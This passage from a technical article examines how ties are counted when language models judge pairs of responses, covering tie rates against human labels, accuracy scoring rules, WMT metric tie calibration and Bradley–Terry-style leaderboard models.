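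Even with the recovery, TRACE doesn't always place ties where people do. With Claude as the judge, TRACE named a winner in every moderate pair, including the nine that both annotators had called ties. On these pairs, it undid the effect of L3 and returned Claude to its L0 verdicts.

### Too many ties in one study, too few in another

Two other studies compare ties with human judgments and find opposite problems. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (February 2026) found that small judges call ties on many pairs that people graded differently. The judges had to decide which of two passages better answered a search query. Every pair had a known winner, because trained assessors had given its two passages different grades. Four open models with three to eight billion parameters called ties on 24% to 45% of the pairs, depending on the model and the year of the test data. Even on the easiest pairs,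 the tie rate was nearly a third.

The prompt forced the judges to choose, and the researchers inferred these ties with the order-swap rule. When a judge chose the same passage in both orders, it was right in about 85% to 93% of cases, well above the 50% expected by chance. That accuracy doesn't carry over to the tied pairs, because the pairs on which a judge chooses the same passage in both orders are probably those with the most obvious winner.

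The researchers interpret the ties as cases in which the model treats the passages as equally relevant, but their data give a reason to doubt this. On around three-quarters of the tied pairs, the model gave contradictory answers in the two orders, each with a probability above 95%. A model that saw no difference and had no other preference should give each answer a probability near 50%. The confident contradictions suggest that the model was choosing by position.

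In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a Qwen model judged each pair four times, under two prompts and in both orders, and some pairs ended with two votes for each response. In 909 of these ties, the judge picked the same position all four times. In 19, it picked the first position under one prompt and the second under the other. The two patterns should be about equally common if order has no effect, so nearly all of these ties came from the judge's tendency to choose one position.

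Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) make the opposite complaint in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*. They had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 conversations from Search Arena, a site where people compare chatbots that search the web. GPT-4.1 could declare a tie but did so in only 4.25% of cases. Human voters called a tie in 20.5% and voted that both responses were bad in another 11.4%, so they picked no winner in about 32%. Human rates were similar in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of votes on pairs of AI responses, with 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad".

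Some of the gap comes from the instructions. GPT-4.1 had instructions to call a tie if the responses cited the same sources and gave "nearly identical information with minor differences". Two good answers that cite different sources don't meet that definition, and neither do two bad answers with different mistakes. But a voter can call a tie for any reason, including not wanting to read two long answers closely.

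GPT-4.1 called few ties, but around two-thirds of them were in conversations where the human voter had not picked a winner either, twice the share expected from random placement. Counts from Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues imply that it tied about 75 of the 3,475 conversations in which the voter picked a winner and about 140 of the roughly 1,630 others. It did better than Claude under L3, whose ties matched people's hardly more often than chance. But GPT-4.1 also named a winner in over 90% of the conversations in which the voter had not.

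The two studies differ in the judges, the texts and the way ties arise, so they don't show that small models tie more or that search passages are harder to separate. The way ties are recorded can alone produce a gap this large. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the model Phi-4 compared continuations of web text in both orders and could call a tie. It did so in 0.3% of its answers, but 22.8% of the comparisons were recorded as ties because the researchers also counted every pair where its verdict changed with the order.

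Ties depend to some extent on how close the responses are in quality. Human votes on Chatbot Arena end in a tie more often when the two models are closely matched, and GPT-4.1 tied more often where people did. But the tie rate also depends on the prompt and the task. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it ranged from about 3% to 31% on the same 400 pairs, depending on the judge and the prompting method. GPT-5 tied 3.9% of pairs when it compared responses directly and far more when it scored them separately. A high tie rate is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good unless the same judge, with the same prompt, ties much less often on pairs with a known gap in quality.

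*K-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on real requests from scientists, and its two strongest systems tied on 39.1% of 534 pairs. The paper describes the systems on those pairs as "indistinguishable to the same judge", which is suitably careful because a scientist might still be able to tell them apart.

### When the judge is weaker than the models it compares

Claude's ties under L3 were easy to diagnose because a softer prompt revealed its preference. An outmatched judge, one less capable at the task than the models it compares, may have no preference to reveal, because it can miss the flaw that makes one response worse.

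Suppose two judges each compare the same 100 pairs of proofs. In 50 pairs both proofs are sound, and in the other 50 one proof has a subtle error. Each judge calls a tie on 45 of the sound pairs. The more capable judge also calls a tie on 5 of the flawed pairs, so 90% of its ties are correct. The outmatched judge calls a tie on 40 of the flawed pairs, so only 53% of its ties are correct, barely more than the 50% it would get by calling every pair a tie. Because both judges report the same verdict, a reader can't tell from a tie alone how likely it is to be correct.

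Asking the judge again with the proofs in the opposite order doesn't show whether a tie is correct, because a judge that can't find an error may see no difference in either order. Forcing it to guess doesn't settle a single case either, since its guess would be arbitrary whether the proofs are equally sound or it has missed the error. Comparing how often judges call ties on pairs with a known error can distinguish those that miss errors from those that don't, but this requires someone who can find the error.

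Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, give a real example of how much less a weaker judge's ties can mean. They had a smaller and a larger version of Google's Gemma 3 compare 200 school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they are to understand. Counting ties by the order-swap rule gives these rates:

| Judge | Ties on the closest quarter of pairs | Ties on the quarter furthest apart |
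|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% |

Both judges called ties more often on close pairs, as they should. But the larger model was about eleven times as likely to call a tie on a close pair as on a distant one, while the smaller model was less than twice as likely. Whenever the smaller model's verdicts conflicted, it chose whichever text came first. Its remaining verdicts were still useful, since they gave a ranking that correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the larger model.

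Brocai and Becker argue from such results that conflicting verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, and that evaluators should worry more about conflicts on distant pairs. They also warn that equal human ratings may hide a difference too small for the rating scale to record. Their second set of texts consists of student essays graded from 1 to 6, and two essays with the same grade may differ in quality. Neither set fully tests an outmatched judge, because the writers were not AI systems stronger than the judge.

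TraceJudgeBench doesn't test one either. Even the two open models chose the more complete response at least 99.5% of the time under L0, so every judge could easily detect the benchmark's moderate gaps.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* comes closest to testing this directly. In that study, models from one half-year judged correct solutions by models from the next. The results are partly reassuring because the study's predictions of each new model's ability did not get worse as the gap between the new models and the weaker, older ones grew. A judge can apparently detect signs of greater ability in work by a model that outperforms it.

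The first reasoning models were the exception. For maths in early 2025, the average squared error was 6.20 for them and 0.24 for ordinary models. Removing the models' long reasoning from the records cut the error to 3.37, but with only five reasoning models, the improvement could be chance. So the unfamiliar style of the reasoning may explain some of the failure, but probably not all.

This study leaves open whether judges call ties when responses are equal. The researchers told the judge that one of the two models was more capable and asked which one, so the judge could not call a tie. This also differs from the usual task of choosing the better response. The researchers left out comparisons between two new models, the pairs in which both responses were most likely to be too strong for the judge to evaluate.

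A direct test would have the judge compare pairs of solutions by models stronger than itself, with the option to call a tie. Experts or proof-checking software would establish which solutions contain an error. If the judge called ties as often when one solution was wrong as when both were right, its ties would not be evidence that the solutions are equally good.

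## How the scoring of ties changes a judge's measured accuracy

Evaluators usually test an AI judge by counting how often its verdicts match people's preferences or verified answers. If the verdict or the label it is compared with is a tie, evaluators need a rule for what counts as a match. That rule can determine which of two judges scores higher.

Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs. People preferred one response in 60 pairs and called the other 40 ties. Judge A always names a winner, and judge B often calls a tie:

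| Outcome | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| The judge picks the response that people preferred | 48 | 36 |
| The judge picks the other response | 12 | 6 |
| People preferred a response, the judge calls a tie | 0 | 18 |
| People called a tie, the judge picks a winner | 40 | 12 |
| Both call a tie | 0 | 28 |

Evaluators commonly turn such counts into an accuracy figure in one of four ways:

| Scoring rule | Pairs included | Judge A | Judge B |
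|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's ties are errors | The 60 with a human winner | 80% | 60% |
| The judge's ties are half right | The same 60 | 80% | 75% |
| Decisive accuracy | Those where both name a winner (60 for A, 42 for B) | 80% | 86% |
| Three-way accuracy | All 100 | 48% | 64% |

Judge A leads by 20 points under the first rule and trails by 16 under the last.

Counting ties as errors penalizes a judge for not guessing. If judge B tossed a coin for each of its 18 ties on these 60 pairs, it would get nine right on average, raising its expected accuracy from 60% to 75% with no improvement in its ability to compare responses. Half credit removes this incentive to guess because a tie then earns the same as a coin toss does on average.

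Decisive accuracy measures how often a judge is right when it names a winner. It doesn't reflect how often the judge names one, so a judge that called ties on 59 of the 60 pairs and got the other one right would score 100%.

Three-way accuracy is the only one of the four that gives credit for correct ties, but it depends on the share of ties in the test set. Judge A matches 80% of the human winners and none of the human ties, while judge B matches 60% of the winners and 70% of the ties. B scores higher only if people call ties on more than about 22% of pairs. With ties on 10% of pairs, A would score 72% and B 61%.

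A judge that never calls a tie can't have a three-way accuracy above the share of pairs in which people chose a winner. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) tested three AI judges on emotional support messages, and they recorded ties in at most 0.4% of any set of comparisons. If people would have called 20% of those pairs ties, even a judge that got every winner right could score only about 80%.

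The reversal between judges A and B also happens with real data. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues compared human votes on Search Arena with verdicts from GPT-4.1 and from a method that checks each response for key facts, or "nuggets". GPT-4.1 agreed with the voter 2,298 times and picked the other response 1,102 times. The nugget method agreed 1,862 times, picked the other response 817 times, and called more ties. If both covered the same 3,475 or so conversations with a human winner, GPT-4.1 leads by 66% to 54% when ties count as errors. The nugget method leads by 70% to 68% on decisive accuracy, which excludes ties.

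### The two agreement figures on MT-Bench

In the summary of their 2023 paper, Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Both figures exclude ties.

Their test set, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement in two ways. One includes every vote and counts GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. The other includes only comparisons in which both sides named a winner. These are the results for the first part of each question:

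| Raters | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons kept without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 |
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% | – |

The results for the second part are similar, at 66% and 85% for GPT-4 and a person, and 67% and 82% for two people.

Excluding ties removes about a third of the comparisons. A rough estimate from the published percentages is that GPT-4 and the person agreed on about 156 of the 484 excluded comparisons (32%), and two people agreed on about 66 of 242 (27%). At least one side called a tie in each of these, so agreement means both did. When one person called a tie, another usually named a winner.

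Human ties like these are weak evidence that two answers are equal, so even a good judge will have modest three-way accuracy against them. The number of ties also depends on the instructions. Zheng and colleagues asked people to use the tie button "sparsely" and let them skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. If the instructions had encouraged ties more, GPT-4's three-way agreement would have changed even if its verdicts had stayed the same.

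GPT-4's higher agreement doesn't mean it judges better than people. If 80% of people prefer answer A, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time, while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point with three voters, two of whom prefer the same answer.

They also compared three judges with votes from the public on Chatbot Arena:

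| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share of comparisons kept without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Leaving out ties cuts GPT-4's lead over Claude from 11 points to 3. Claude and GPT-3.5 also swap places, though a one-point difference means little. Vicuna-13B, a small open model that Zheng and colleagues trained on Arena votes, reached 56.8% with ties, about seven points behind GPT-4, and 85.5% without them, less than two points behind.

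The figures that exclude ties also cover different comparisons for each judge. Claude's 84% comes from the 48% of comparisons in which both it and the voter named a winner, and these were probably easier than average. A fairer test would use only the comparisons in which all the judges named a winner.

The figures with ties have a different flaw, because counting contradictory verdicts as ties can reward position bias. When Zheng and colleagues had the judges compare two similar answers by GPT-3.5, Claude favoured whichever came first in 75% of cases.

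### How newer benchmarks score ties

Newer benchmarks use different rules for scoring ties. *JudgeBench* has 350 pairs of responses by GPT-4o, each with one correct response and one with subtle errors. The judge sees each pair in both orders. It gets the pair right if it picks the correct response twice, or once with a tie in the other order. Two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as an error. Under Zheng and colleagues' stricter rule, a win in one order and a tie in the other would be a tie overall.

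Counting two ties as an error is reasonable here because every pair has a right answer. But the rule also changes how well a judge can do by guessing. The paper compares all its results with a random baseline of 50%, which suits a reward model because its verdict can't change with the order. A judge that picks A or B at random in each order gets both verdicts right only 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first response scores zero. A judge that chooses at random between A, B and a tie succeeds 33% of the time, because a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other still count as a success.

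The paper describes most of the fine-tuned judges as significantly below the random baseline. One of them, Prometheus 2 7B, scored 34.9%, which is low but higher than separate coin tosses would produce.

The rule also affects the comparison between AI judges and reward models. A judge that Skywork built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.4%, and the company's reward model of the same size scored 62.3%. The judge never called a tie, but it contradicted itself on 18.9% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. With half credit for those pairs, it would have scored 62.9%, which is also its expected accuracy if an evaluator asks once per pair, in a random order. The reward model's nine-point lead therefore comes entirely from how the benchmark scores contradictions, and it matters mainly to evaluators who need the same verdict in both orders.

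The cause of a low score can't be identified from the score alone. With one prompt, Mistral-7B showed strong position bias, picking the first response in 624 of 700 judgments, and scored 7.4%. With another, it called a tie in 618 of 700 and scored 6.6%. Another judge, PandaLM, called 479 ties in 700 judgments and scored 13.1%. It can read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to cut the beginning off many responses. Some of its ties may have been reasonable given what was left.

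*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark for picking the best of several responses, gives each response half a point when verdicts contradict each other. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lets judges output only A or B, so they can't declare a tie. RewardBench counts equal scores as a failure.

The most generous rule counts any tie as agreement, so two judges disagree only when they pick opposite winners. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) uses this rule to measure agreement between two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o called ties in 32% of comparisons and Llama in 17%. Across six sets of comparisons, the judges gave the same verdict between 30.5% and 76.5% of the time. Under the generous rule, agreement rose to at least 86.5% in every set. The paper concludes that agreement is high if one allows for uncertainty, but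 a judge that always called a tie would score perfect agreement with any other judge under this rule.

Some researchers correct for agreement that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa does this with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. If winners are split evenly between the first and second positions, kappa is 0.26 for judge A and 0.45 for judge B on all 100 pairs. It still depends on which pairs the evaluator includes. On the 60 pairs for judge A and the 42 for judge B in which both sides name a winner, it is 0.60 and 0.71.

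*Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks judges by kappa on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and some judges' ranks change considerably between the three. The scoring of ties may be one reason, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks. For most of the 16 judges in one part of the study, swapping the responses changed the verdict more often on JudgeBench than on the easier MT-Bench, and for three it did so at least 2.4 times as often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. Counting these contradictions as errors will therefore tend to widen the gap between these two judges and the rest.

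### The same dispute in machine translation

Machine translation researchers had been changing their rule for ties since 2010. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular competition for metrics, which are programs that score translations, and compares each metric's scores with human scores. For individual sentences, the organisers mostly used versions of Kendall's coefficient, which measures how often a metric and the human raters put two translations in the same order. It runs from −1, when they always disagree, to 1, when they always agree.

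As Deutsch and colleagues show in *Ties Matter*, the versions that WMT used from 2010 to 2020 all ignore pairs that the human raters tied. They differ only in how they treat the metric's ties. Let *C* be the number of pairs in the right order, *D* the number in the wrong order and *T* the number that only the metric ties. Each version is then one of the rules from the worked example, rescaled by doubling the accuracy and subtracting one:

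| Years in use | Formula | Equivalent rule | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 and 2017–2020 | (C − D − T) / (C + D + T) | Ties are errors | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) | Decisive accuracy | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D) / (C + D + T) | Ties are half right | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In 2021 and 2022, WMT used tau-b, a standard version of Kendall's tau that takes human ties into account but gives no credit for correctly predicting one.

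This mattered more as ties became common. The 53% tie rate mentioned earlier is for English–German translations in the 2022 data, where experts found no errors in either translation for 40% of all pairs. The tie rates were 42% for Chinese–English and 44% for English–Russian. Deutsch and colleagues argue that these ties are more trustworthy than those in older crowdsourced ratings. They are probably also more reliable than the ties on MT-Bench, which came from general preferences rather than error counts.

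Deutsch and colleagues propose three-way accuracy instead. In their notation, the subscripts *h* and *m* show whether only the human scores tie, only the metric's scores tie, or both do:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

They illustrate the problem with six translations. The human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and metric 2 gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The six translations make 15 pairs, and the human scores tie six of them. Metric 1 ties the same six and orders eight of the other nine correctly, so its accuracy is 14/15, or 93%. Metric 2 orders all nine correctly but misses every tie, so its accuracy is 9/15, or 60%.

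All three older formulas give metric 1 a score of 0.78 and metric 2 a perfect score of 1, the same as a metric that copies the human scores exactly. Tau-b gives them nearly equal scores, 0.78 for metric 1 and 0.77 for metric 2.

The older coefficients also let a metric improve its result by giving the same score to every translation of the sentences that are hardest for it to rank. WMT often calculated the coefficient separately for the translations of each source sentence and then averaged the results. When all of a sentence's translations are tied, many versions of the coefficient require dividing by zero, and in practice the sentence drops out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated the effect by rounding the scores of a strong metric, Metric-X, into a few wide bands. Its average correlation rose by a large margin while the number of sentences in the average fell.

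The paper doesn't suggest that anyone cheated in this way, but the loophole did affect a real comparison. On English–German, a metric called MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's figure covered only 773 source sentences, against 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher, at 0.296.

### Tie calibration

Three-way accuracy puts metrics that rarely give equal scores at a disadvantage. Metric-X gives scores with many decimal places and tied only 0.7% of English–German pairs, so it missed nearly all the human ties. Its accuracy was 32.5%, while a dummy metric that tied every pair scored 53.4%.

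Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration, which looks for the score difference below which it is best to call a tie:

1. For every pair of translations, calculate the difference between the metric's two scores.
2. Sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
3. Calculate the accuracy with only exact ties.
4. Go through the list and turn each pair into a tie, updating the counts. The new tie is correct if the human scores also tie.
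5. After each new size of difference, recalculate the accuracy.
6. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

Metric 2 from the example shows how this works:

| Largest difference that counts as a tie | Correct ties | Correct orderings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 47% |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

Calibration raises metric 2 to only 67%, because its scores differ as much between equal translations as between unequal ones. Metric 1 stays at 93%, since any wider threshold would turn correct orderings into ties.

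If a dataset is too large to check every pair, a sample is enough. Using 10% of the pairs changed the accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The choice of measure had a large effect on the English–German rankings. The following table shows five of the 18 metrics, with the dummy included. GEMBA-GPT-4 is an AI judge that uses pointwise scoring:

| Metric | Pairs tied | Rank when ties are errors | Rank by tau-b | Three-way accuracy and rank | The same after calibration |
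|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 1 | 4 | 32.5% (11) | 60.5% (1) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 2 | 5 | 32.5% (12) | 59.4% (3) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 16 | 2 | 58.2% (1) | 58.2% (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 15 | 1 | 56.7% (3) | 57.3% (6) |
| Dummy that always ties | 100% | 18 | 17 | 53.4% (4) | 53.4% (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first or fifteenth depending on the coefficient. When ties counted as errors, replacing MaTESe's ties with random choices would have raised its coefficient from −0.46 to about 0.15.

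Calibration can add ties but can't remove them. MaTESe gained nothing from it, because its scores were already so coarse that the best threshold was zero. The same would happen with an AI judge that gives most strong responses a 9. A judge that returns only a letter has no scores to calibrate, though an evaluator could use the probabilities it assigns to each letter instead.

No calibrated metric can score below a dummy that calls every pair a tie, because a wide enough threshold makes the metric do the same. REUSE, a metric whose orderings were slightly worse than chance, rose from 31.9% to 53.4% after calibration. The best metric scored only about seven points higher, so a calibrated accuracy of 55% or 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the human scores tie.

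Deutsch and colleagues tested whether a tie threshold chosen on one dataset works on another, using the metric BLEURT-20 and WMT data from 2021 and 2022. For English–German, the best threshold differed by 0.03 between the two years, and using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. The threshold did not transfer for Chinese–English. They suspect this was because human ties made up only 23% of pairs in 2021 but 41% in 2022, so the 2021 data gave almost no reason to predict a tie.

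They recommend choosing the threshold on the test set itself, because the aim is to compare metrics fairly, not to find a threshold for later use. This is reasonable for ranking metrics when all of them are treated the same way. But the resulting accuracy is a best case. A developer who has to fix the threshold before seeing any human labels should expect lower accuracy, particularly if ties are much more or less common among the new responses.

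A single accuracy figure can also hide which kinds of judgments a metric gets right. COMET-22 was better at finding ties than at ordering unequal translations at nearly every threshold. Many of the human ties were between two flawless translations, and most of the ties that calibration added for Metric-X were between high-scoring translations. Deutsch and colleagues therefore suggest reporting separate figures for ties and for orderings. When Judge B calls a tie, people agree 61% of the time (28 of 46), and it finds 70% of the human ties (28 of 40). When it names a winner, people agree 67% of the time (36 of 54), and it finds 60% of the human winners (36 of 60).

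### What a report of judge accuracy must state

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the reference labels are ties. Readers also need to know who supplied those labels and what instructions they had, since voters who avoid the tie button produce a different test from experts who count errors. If several people labelled each pair, the report should give their agreement using the same tie rule as for the judge. Otherwise, readers could compare a judge's 66% with ties included to people's 81% with ties excluded.

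The report also needs to state whether the judge could call a tie, whether it saw both orders, and how the evaluator combined the two verdicts. If the judge picks the right response in one order and calls a tie in the other, the combined verdict is a win on JudgeBench and a tie on MT-Bench. If the evaluator inferred ties from scores, the report should also give the threshold and the data used to choose it.

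Evaluators also have to decide how to score unusable verdicts. Prometheus 2 judges sometimes answered JudgeBench questions with "10/10" or "Neither A nor B". "Neither A nor B" could mean a tie or that both responses are bad, but the researchers counted it as invalid. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies judges that mark an AI agent's work as a pass or a fail. If a verdict is still unreadable after a second attempt, the paper's main analysis counts it as a fail, and another analysis leaves it out. Evaluators could report ties both ways too, so readers can see whether the choice changes the result.

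A judge's ties and winners can change between runs, so the number of runs matters. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared two Gemini models' answers to 80 prompts, ten times with the answers in each order, and were allowed to call ties. One judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 92.5% of the prompts in each order. The second judge did so on 82% in one order and 76% in the reverse order.

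A report of decisive accuracy should also give the share of pairs it covers. Better still, the evaluator can publish the five counts from the first table above, with separate counts for each order if the judge saw the pairs in both orders. Readers can then calculate accuracy by whichever rule fits their use, and estimate how the judge would do on data with more or fewer ties.

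## How leaderboards count ties, and what this does to rankings

A leaderboard turns thousands of verdicts into one score per model. Most leaderboards do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every comparison has a winner, so their operators need a rule for counting ties. The rule affects the gap between two models' scores and sometimes which one ranks higher. Much of the evidence on these rules comes from human votes on Chatbot Arena, but the formulas work the same way for verdicts from AI judges.

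The Bradley–Terry model gives each model *i* a positive strength, *π*ᵢ. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of their comparisons. The evaluator chooses the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter, because doubling every strength doesn't change the probabilities.

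Leaderboards usually publish the strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A strength ratio of *r* corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀ *r* points, so odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400 points.

### Four ways to count a tie

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 questions. A wins 30 times, B wins 10 times, and 60 comparisons end in ties.

The simplest rule is to drop the ties. That leaves 30 wins against 10, which gives a strength ratio of 3 and a gap of 191 points. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, a live leaderboard, excludes ties from its win rates and comparison counts.

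Another rule gives each model half a win for a tie. A then has 60 wins and B has 40, so the ratio is 1.5 and the rating gap is 70 points. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chatbot Arena's operators used this rule in a 2024 paper on their method.

The other two rules build ties into the model. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967. They assumed that the judge can't separate two competitors when the difference between them, as it appears in that comparison, is smaller than some threshold *η*. This is the same idea as the earlier model of bold and cautious judges, with a slightly different distribution for the random variation. If *ν* stands for *e* to the power *η*, the probabilities are

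$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\pi_i\pi_j(\nu^2 - 1)}{(\pi_i + \nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

and the probability that *j* wins has the same form as the first, with *i* and *j* exchanged. A threshold of zero makes *ν* equal to 1, which removes ties and restores the Bradley–Terry model. For A and B, a *ν* of 4.58 and a strength ratio of 1.96 reproduce the record exactly, and the gap is 117 points.

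Davidson's 1970 model starts from a principle about choice that Luce had set out in 1959, which is that the odds between two options shouldn't depend on what else is on offer. A tie option may take votes from both models, but the ratio of A's wins to B's should stay the same. Davidson therefore gives the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two models' strengths:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}$$

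Here *ν* measures how readily the judge calls ties, and when it is zero the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The geometric mean makes a tie most likely when the two strengths are equal. For A and B, the strength ratio is 3 and the gap is 191 points, the same as when ties are dropped.

The four rules differ in what they imply about the 60 ties. Each strength ratio predicts how often A would win if the judge had to choose every time, and so how the ties would have split:

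| Rule | Strength ratio | Gap in Elo points | Implied split of the 60 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 1.50 | 70 | 30 to A, 30 to B |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.96 | 117 | 36 to A, 24 to B |
| Davidson | 3.00 | 191 | 45 to A, 15 to B |
| Ties dropped | 3.00 | 191 | 45 to A, 15 to B |

Counting a tie as half a win for each side treats the tied comparisons as evenly split. Davidson's model and dropping the ties both assume that A has the same advantage in the tied comparisons as in the decided ones. Rao–Kupper falls in between because it treats the 40 decided comparisons as those with unusually large differences, which exaggerate A's advantage.

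No one can tell from the votes alone which split is right. An even split is correct if the tied responses are equal, but Peirce and Jastrow did better than chance even when they reported zero confidence, which suggests that an even split gives A too small a share of the ties when its responses are better.

### When the rule changes the order

A comes first under every rule when there are only two models, but the rule can change who comes first when there are more. Suppose X and Y each face Z 100 times. X has the record from the example, with 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties. Y has 58 wins, 32 losses and 10 ties.

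| Rule | X's lead over Z | Y's lead over Z | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 70 | 92 | Y |
| Ties dropped | 191 | 103 | X |
| Rao–Kupper, one *ν* for both pairs | 69 | 131 | Y |
| Davidson, one *ν* for both pairs | 111 | 146 | Y |
| Rao–Kupper, a separate *ν* for each pair | 117 | 94 | X |
| Davidson, a separate *ν* for each pair | 191 | 103 | X |

The last four rows show how the tie models work. With one *ν* for the whole leaderboard, both pairs should tie at similar rates unless the strength gap is larger in one pair than in the other. X and Z tie far more often than the shared *ν* predicts for models 191 points apart, so the formula rates them closer together. When each pair has its own *ν*, that parameter accounts for a high tie rate, which no longer counts as evidence that the two models are close in strength.

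X and Z may tie because they are nearly equal, or because they come from the same developer and phrase their answers alike, which makes their differences harder to see.

Counting each tie as half a win gives the same ranking as Davidson's model with one *ν* when every pair of models is compared equally often. Both methods fit each model's total of wins plus half its ties, so the model with the higher total ranks higher, and only the sizes of the gaps between models differ. Dropping ties can change the ranking because models then get no credit for the comparisons they tied.

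### A tie rate that varies between pairs

Ameli and colleagues tested these models on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their data, from September 2024, covered 129 chatbots and 1,374,996 votes, of which 20.4% were ties. The original Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which each have one tie parameter, had errors of more than 10% on ties.

A separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs would have risked overfitting, which means matching chance patterns in the data. Ameli and colleagues instead build the parameters from numbers that belong to the individual chatbots. In their factored tie model, the threshold for chatbots *i* and *j* is

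$$\eta_{ij} = g_i \cdot \varphi_j + g_j \cdot \varphi_i$$

Each *g* is a short list of numbers that the model learns for one chatbot. Each *φ* is a list of the same length that the researchers fix in advance. The dots mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If each list had one entry and every *φ* were 1, the threshold would be the sum of the two chatbots' tendencies to tie. Longer lists let a chatbot tie often with some opponents and rarely with others. The researchers also considered multiplying the two chatbots' contributions, but then a low value for one chatbot would have suppressed its ties with every opponent.

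The factored model cut the errors on ties from about 10% to about 0.1%. Ameli and colleagues report a comparable improvement for wins and losses. This is strong evidence against the single-parameter models' assumption that ties on Chatbot Arena depend only on the gap between two models' strengths.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The version of the model behind Ameli and colleagues' main ranking has 20 tie parameters per chatbot, or 2,580 in total, which is not many fewer than the number of chatbot pairs. An average pair has about 400 votes, so a tie rate near 20% has a sampling error of about two percentage points. A model that matches each pair's tie rate much more closely than that is probably fitting some chance variation too. However, Ameli and colleagues report better predictions as well as a closer fit, which suggests that much of the pattern is real.

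The better fit changed the ranking little. Ameli and colleagues compared rankings from 30 versions of the models, including Bradley–Terry with ties counted as half wins and with no ties. The rankings were highly correlated, and the top chatbots kept stable positions while lower-ranked ones moved more. How the models treated ties affected the order less than whether they allowed chatbots' performances to be correlated. An operator can therefore use a simple rule to find which chatbots lead, at least with more than a million votes, but needs a more complex one to predict how often two chatbots will tie.

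### Do ties show that two models are equal?

Every treatment except dropping ties counts a tie as some evidence that two models are close in strength. But in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that a tie often reflects the question more than the models. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a much weaker one will both answer Paris.

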